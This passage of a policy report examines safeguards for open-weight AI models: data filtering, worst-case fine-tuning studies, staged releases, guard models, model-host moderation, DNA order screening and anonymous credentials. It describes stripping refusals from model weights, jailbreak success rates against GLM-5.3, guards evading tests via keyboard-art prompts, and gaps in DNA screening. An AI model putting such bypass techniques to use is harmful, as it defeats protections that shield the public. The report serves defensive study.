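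Circuit breaking helped here because it made models bad at answering even when they were given the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either defence alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the paper. Adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often made filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions.

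O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the answer is spread across dozens of papers, which a novice would struggle to find and combine but a capable model might handle well. OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially raises its models' scores on tests of biological risk.

### Facts and skills

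Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. The table draws on evidence reviewed by Casper et al. and O'Brien et al., and on later releases.

| What the developer wants to prevent | Does filtering suit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as dangerous virology | Yes, if the filter covers the surrounding field | The model cannot easily work out facts it has never seen |
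| Knowledge of one niche topic in a field that the model otherwise learns | Poorly, on current evidence | The rest of the field may help fill the gap |
| Hacking | Doubtful | It draws on programming and reasoning, which the developer wants to keep |
| Abusive language, or willingness to help criminals | Poorly | These need no specialist facts, and a model may learn what to refuse from bad examples |

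Hacking is the hardest skill to filter out of training data, because attackers look for software flaws in much the same way as programmers who want to fix them. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot cut the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched a strong hosted model at hacking.

The effect of filtering also depends on how much is removed. OpenAI filtered harmful material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several collections of biology text. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved. gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. A model can still learn plenty from the remaining text, so this is weak evidence against the effectiveness of the much more thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

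To avoid choosing between a safe model and a capable one, some researchers train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, which the developer can delete before publication. The developer could keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted customers. So far the method has worked only in small models.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

A developer that has filtered its data still needs to know how dangerous the model could become once people alter it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore made altered versions of the kind it worried about. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

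The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not train a similar model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals, after which it complied with almost every unsafe request and remained as capable as before. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

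OpenAI's safety policy sets a "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers' main comparison was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below the threshold.

| Tests of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often narrowly |
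| Biology, four tests with SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

On one of the biology tests, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the altered version beat OpenAI's estimate of an expert's score. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would have learned nothing from this test about what the model knew. But even the altered version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

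The hacking version improved little. gpt-oss had not refused the hacking tests to begin with, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level puzzles. A patient attacker could make that many attempts offline, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

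OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after concluding that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available from other open-weight models. The comparison probably overstated the increase, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training. They also acknowledged that an attacker with more data or better tools might get more out of gpt-oss than they had.

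Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* credits OpenAI for delaying the release to do more testing, but objects that it judged the results by its own standards and without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, but OpenAI alone made the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

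### Added risk, and added to what

OpenAI based its decision largely on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can measure either amount directly, so developers compare a model's test scores with those of existing models, and the answer depends on which models they choose. According to the company's figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, barely above the hosted Fable 5's 83.8, and trailed Fable at exploiting them. It therefore added little compared with Fable. It added more compared with Z.ai's previous open-weight model, scoring 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws where the earlier model had scored 24.4.

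The comparison with open-weight models is more relevant to misuse, because Fable's filters restrict criminals' access to much of its hacking ability. A hosted model is a fair baseline only to the extent that criminals can get past its safeguards. OpenAI assumed that they could, and used a version of o3 without refusals in its biology tests.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose a test rates dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and developers ignore any gain of up to three points over the best downloadable model. Ten releases could raise the best downloadable model's score by 30 points, even if every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and advised developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

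The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is meant to do both. It compares a new model with existing ones and assesses whether society could cope with the most dangerous version that somebody could make from it. This depends on who could get the model, where they might use it, what it could do once altered, and how well prepared society is. A biology model might therefore be too dangerous today but acceptable once more DNA suppliers screen their orders. The result places the model in one of three zones.

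| Zone | Judgment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even if people alter the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Withhold the weights |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot add safeguards later. That is sensible, but they leave the overall weighing to each developer's judgment, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. They also recommend the lightest checks for models much less capable than the best hosted ones. Such a model could still be more dangerous than any that people can already download, so its developer should run more than the lightest checks.

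### How Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners tested it first, and wider access through an API followed. KIberblick reports that Z.ai missed its announced date for the weights and published them on 28 August. The company said it had used the two weeks for extra safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model's licence also requires a security review before any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue offers it as a service.

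A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of model weights for safety reasons. Concordia later wrote the November framework with Z.ai, which presents this release as a good example, so a more independent assessment is needed.

The available outside assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), is unfavourable, though it comes from Anthropic, a competitor. In its tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had described three protections: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only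 the refusal training is part of the weights. Years of research on tamper resistance have not made such training permanent, so two more weeks of work could hardly have done so.

The delay may have been more useful to defenders. The organisations in Project Glasswing, which had used Claude Mythos Preview since that spring, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had months to work before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, whereas Z.ai's partners had only two weeks.

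### Central control on loan

In a staged release, an open-weight developer has a host's control over a model temporarily by offering it only through an API before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If users discover an unexpected danger during the API stage, the developer can retrain the model or decide not to publish the weights.

Offering a model through an API before releasing its weights shows how people use it and how they get around its refusals. It shows much less about what someone could do by changing the weights, so a month without incidents on an API does not replace a worst-case study. A developer should also decide beforehand what finding would stop the release, because a staged release only postpones the risk if the weights will be published on a fixed date whatever the tests show.

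Developers can also stage the release of a family of models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling model but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A smaller model is not necessarily safer to publish, since more people have the hardware to run and alter it.

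The case for withholding weights also depends on what competitors do. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Releasing the cautious company's model then adds less risk, so there is less reason to keep withholding its weights.

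## Safeguards run by users, hosts and outside institutions

After a developer publishes a capable model, others can still act to prevent harm. A company that builds on the model can filter its use, a website can refuse to distribute altered copies, and a laboratory supplier can turn down a dangerous order. None of them needs the developer's help, although some become central operators themselves.

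### Guard models on the deployer's own machine

A guard model is a classifier that anyone can download and run beside a main model. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that runs an open-weight chatbot can use one to get some of the protection that a provider's filters give, without sending its customers' conversations to anyone.

Most guard models learn a fixed list of forbidden subjects in training. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy the deployer has written, reasons about whether a text breaks it, and returns a label and its reasoning. A poison-control centre could allow questions about lethal doses that a school would block, and could change the rule by editing its policy.

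OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the hosted GPT-5 and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that the reasoning takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's own services use smaller classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines.

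*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The table shows some of those whose weights anyone can download. All are guard models except gpt-oss-120b, a general model that the researchers prompted to say whether each text was harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught | Delay per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
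| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.72 s |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 s |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 s |

How much harmful content is caught therefore depends heavily on which guard a deployer chooses, and also on its settings. The Qwen3Guard figures count texts that the model labelled "controversial" as harmful. When that label is not treated as harmful, the larger version caught only 82.3% of harmful requests.

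The real false alarm rates could be higher than the test found, because it used only 300 harmless requests and left out borderline ones. A guard that flagged none of the 300 could still wrongly flag as many as 1.3% of harmless requests, or 130,000 in every 10 million.

Guards also struggle with disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues tested specialised jailbreak detectors on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, and every detector flagged more than a quarter of them on average. One, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. When the researchers drew harmful requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of them.

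A guard's score can change considerably with the test. *RealGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on five other collections of examples, where it caught only 53% of harmful answers. A deployer should therefore try several guards on examples from its own service before choosing one.

Guard models are cheap to run. The larger Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when handling them one at a time, and 0.4 cents when handling them in batches. Most deployers will probably spend more on staff to choose a guard, review its mistakes and install new versions.

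A guard model, like any filter its user can delete, works only for deployers who want it, such as a company that runs a homework assistant for children. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models that people had tailored to uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Only 45 came with the standard safety filter for such models, and eight of those included instructions for switching it off.

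The company's customers cannot remove the guard, so for them it works much like a hosted provider's filter. Control moves from one provider to many deployers, each of which can set its own rules.

### Labels, gates and removals at model hosts

Sites that distribute models can remove harmful ones or make them harder to find. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the current list of actions Hugging Face takes, and Hugging Face's older *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also lists gating.

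| Action | Effect | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" label | Visitors see a warning and click to continue | People who arrive by accident |
| Unranking | The model loses prominence on the site | People who are only browsing |
| Gating | Visitors must accept conditions or get approval before downloading | Some casual misusers, if somebody checks the applicants |
| Removal | The page and files disappear | People who cannot find another copy |
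| Account suspension | The uploader loses access | Uploaders who do not open another account |

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository (a model's page and files) opens a public discussion. The discussion makes the process visible but also alerts the uploader and may draw attention to the model.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. It is less clear about models that have only had their refusals removed. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with tags showing that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, behind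 a page of conditions, as did other people's models that were openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one and left the others.

Hosts may have reason to leave some of these models up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Defenders such as Hugging Face's own security team may need such a model. But if a site judges models by how uploaders describe them, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

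Image models cause more immediate harm. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of the nine leading image tools it tested on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of tools had any moderation. The European Commission said it was examining the findings, according to MLex.

Even a strict site cannot stop other sites from hosting the models it bans. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the models they identified were copies that one site had taken from another. On 23 April 2025 Civitai, a large site for image models, tightened its rules, and the next day many of the affected models appeared on CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy. By May 2026, Civitai had banned 997 of the 8,318 such models on CivArchive. The researchers could not count banned models that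 had disappeared everywhere, so this figure does not show how often bans fail.

Many of these models would not endanger anyone. Wang and colleagues counted any model that at least one major site's rules prohibited or restricted, so their total includes models that make legal pornography or pictures of copyrighted cartoon characters. It also includes 1,105 models that sexualise minors and 935 that imitate real people.

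CivArchive stores many of its files on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories, 80% of which had a missing or empty description, so users had little information for deciding whether to report them. Only 424 accounts had uploaded all these files, so Hugging Face could remove a large part of the archive by investigating those accounts.

Sites could also share digital fingerprints of files they have banned. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, so a site could recognise an exact copy without inspecting it, even if someone had renamed it. Changing the file slightly would produce a different code, so fingerprints would mostly catch people who re-upload files unaltered.

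Shared lists would give hosting sites more power, and they do not always use the power they have consistently. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced that the chip maker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main hosting site, for $12.9 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia broke that promise, the site's 18 million users could move their files elsewhere, but rebuilding the audience would take much longer.

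### Screening orders for DNA

Causing some harms takes more than information. Building a virus from a published genetic sequence, for example, requires physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Özcan and colleagues call such supply points "critical chokepoints" and want closer checks on DNA orders.

A careful supplier checks an order in several steps:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. It also compares the protein that the DNA would produce, because different sequences can produce the same protein.
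2. If there is a close match, a specialist decides whether the piece is dangerous or also occurs in harmless organisms.
3. Staff check who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. It may also report the customer to the authorities.

Suppliers that belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen both orders and customers. The group has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes commercially. That covers ordinary business well, but a criminal can avoid screening by finding one supplier that doesn't do it.

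Tests have exposed gaps even among suppliers that check orders. In an FBI-approved experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that they had used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins and that some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After software updates, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been dangerous.

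Repeated attempts also matter. As an illustration, suppose each supplier independently catches 90% of dangerous orders and somebody tries ten suppliers. The chance that at least one fills the order is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But at least one of the ten will almost certainly notice something wrong. If suppliers reported refused orders to a shared body, that body could warn the others. Screening would then work much better than the individual suppliers' figures suggest, but it would require a new central record of customers.

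Governments have relied mostly on voluntary action and funding conditions. In 2024 the White House set rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the rules be replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain has published voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

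Screening mainly takes up the time of suppliers' specialists, who review matches, and it can delay legitimate research on viruses and vaccines. Free screening software is available. Suppliers can run one program, the Common Mechanism, on their own computers. Another, SecureDNA, checks encrypted sequences through a shared service, which keeps customers' designs private but makes suppliers depend on whoever runs it.

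Screening DNA orders moves control to DNA suppliers and the people who maintain the screening databases. That control is much narrower than an AI provider's, since it affects only people who order DNA and does not require anyone to read their conversations. Desktop DNA printers could weaken this control by letting laboratories bypass suppliers. Manufacturers could build screening into the printers, but that would raise the same questions about locks and updates as controls in AI chips.

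### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A software patch protects a computer whether the attacker uses a hosted model, a stolen one or no AI at all. AI makes it more important to install patches quickly. In Anthropic's tests, which Stokel-Walker cites, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Developers usually fix a known flaw soon after learning of it, so people who have not installed the fix are most at risk.

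AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws, and for each one the software's maintainers have to confirm the report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 60, it will have 480 unfixed flaws after a year. Finding more flaws would then add to the backlog without making anyone safer.

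AI can also write and test fixes, so the backlog may shrink. Installing them is harder to speed up, because every user has to update their own software. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the main flaw behind the WannaCry attack, two months before the attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Some medical equipment cannot run newer software, and hospitals may have to test an update before using it on machines that patients depend on.

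Money for maintainers and replacement equipment would help more than another tool for finding flaws. Automatic updates would also help home users, but they give the software's maker a permanent way to change users' devices. Organisations with enough staff can avoid this by testing and installing patches themselves.

### Fraud and fake images

AI makes it easier to imitate people, but a fraudster still has to get the money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were AI imitations of colleagues. If the employee had called a manager on a number already on file, or if a second person had needed to approve the transfers, the fraud would probably have failed however good the imitations were.

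Banks can add checks too. British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. Since October 2024 they have had to repay most victims who were tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 each. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop fraud early. These measures also delay some honest customers' payments and give banks more power to hold up people's money.

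Making sexual images of real people causes harm, and the harm grows as the images spread. Srikumar and colleagues point out that social media companies can limit that spread even when they had nothing to do with the AI model. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law helps victims somewhat, but they have to find the images themselves, and copies can circulate in private messages that no platform reviews.

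### Proving a fact without giving a name

A credential could let somebody prove that they belong to a licensed security team without showing a passport or naming their employer. The cryptography for this already exists. Suppose a hosted model blocks a team's request to analyse attack code:

1. Before any attack, the team shows its registration to an issuer, such as a national cybersecurity agency. The issuer signs a digital statement that the holder is a licensed security team, with an expiry date. The team stores the statement with a secret number.
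2. When the model blocks the request, the provider sends the team a new random number and asks for proof of a licence.
3. The team's software produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the team holds a valid signed statement without revealing the statement itself. The calculation includes the random number, so nobody can record the proof and use it again.
4. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key and relaxes the filter for that task. It learns that a licensed team sent the request, but not which one.

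Misuse is harder to punish when the provider doesn't know the name of the team using the model. One solution is for the credential to generate a code that stays the same at one provider but is different at every other provider. A provider can then block the code of a team that misuses the model, but providers can't track a team by comparing records.

The issuer can also publish a list of cancelled credentials and require each proof to show that the holder's credential is not on it. But it first has to find out whose credential to cancel. Some designs include the holder's encrypted name in each proof, and an independent body can decrypt it if it sees evidence of abuse. That body could also expose an innocent team, so it would need clear rules and outside supervision. Making credentials expire quickly would limit the damage if one were stolen.

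Privacy also depends on how many teams hold the same credential. If a country licenses only four, the provider has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right team, and the account's payment details or the files themselves may identify it.

OpenMined proposes a related approach for cases like the Hugging Face lockout. The request could have included verifiable claims about who sent the logs, which systems they came from and why the team wanted them analysed, and the provider could then have granted a narrow exception. The idea is reasonable, but OpenMined develops this kind of technology and is looking for partners to adopt it. In its proposal, OpenMined does not say who would issue the credentials behind these claims or how anyone would withdraw one, and it gives no example of a provider accepting such claims.

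In July, Hugging Face needed a quick way to show that it was the victim, not anonymity. The proposal has a weakness here, because the intruders had stolen passwords and access keys and might also have stolen a credential kept on the same systems. A separate physical key would be safer. Proof of where the logs came from also does not show what somebody will do with the analysis, so an exception should cover reading attack code but not writing more of it.

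If providers accepted a shared credential for verified defenders instead of each running its own programme, a team would not have to apply to every company separately. The credential's issuers would then decide who counts as a defender. A freelance researcher, or a team in a country without a recognised issuer, could still be shut out, so providers should accept credentials from several issuers. People running a downloaded model do not need a credential.

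### Slow and uneven protection

Defences outside the AI model take years to build, while developers can publish a more capable model every few months. These defences also protect some people much better than others. A large bank can hire security staff, but a village clinic may not have anyone to install updates. A criminal can look for the country with the weakest rules on DNA synthesis. The work and expense also fall on hospitals, suppliers and volunteers who had no say in the model's release.

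These are good reasons not to treat such defences as permission to publish anything, but the defences are still just as necessary, because hosting protects nobody from a model that a developer in another country has released or a thief has copied. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops a customer who used any of these models, and could stop one who used a future model. Withholding a model helps only if institutions use the delay to prepare. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes share what they learn with the agencies that already handle chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which would at least let those agencies start preparing before the weights are public.

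These safeguards are weakest where nobody controls a step needed to cause the harm. Someone who wants to harass a former partner with fake images needs only a computer and a phone number to send them to. Here, removing the model from popular sites and punishing the person afterwards may be the most anyone can do.
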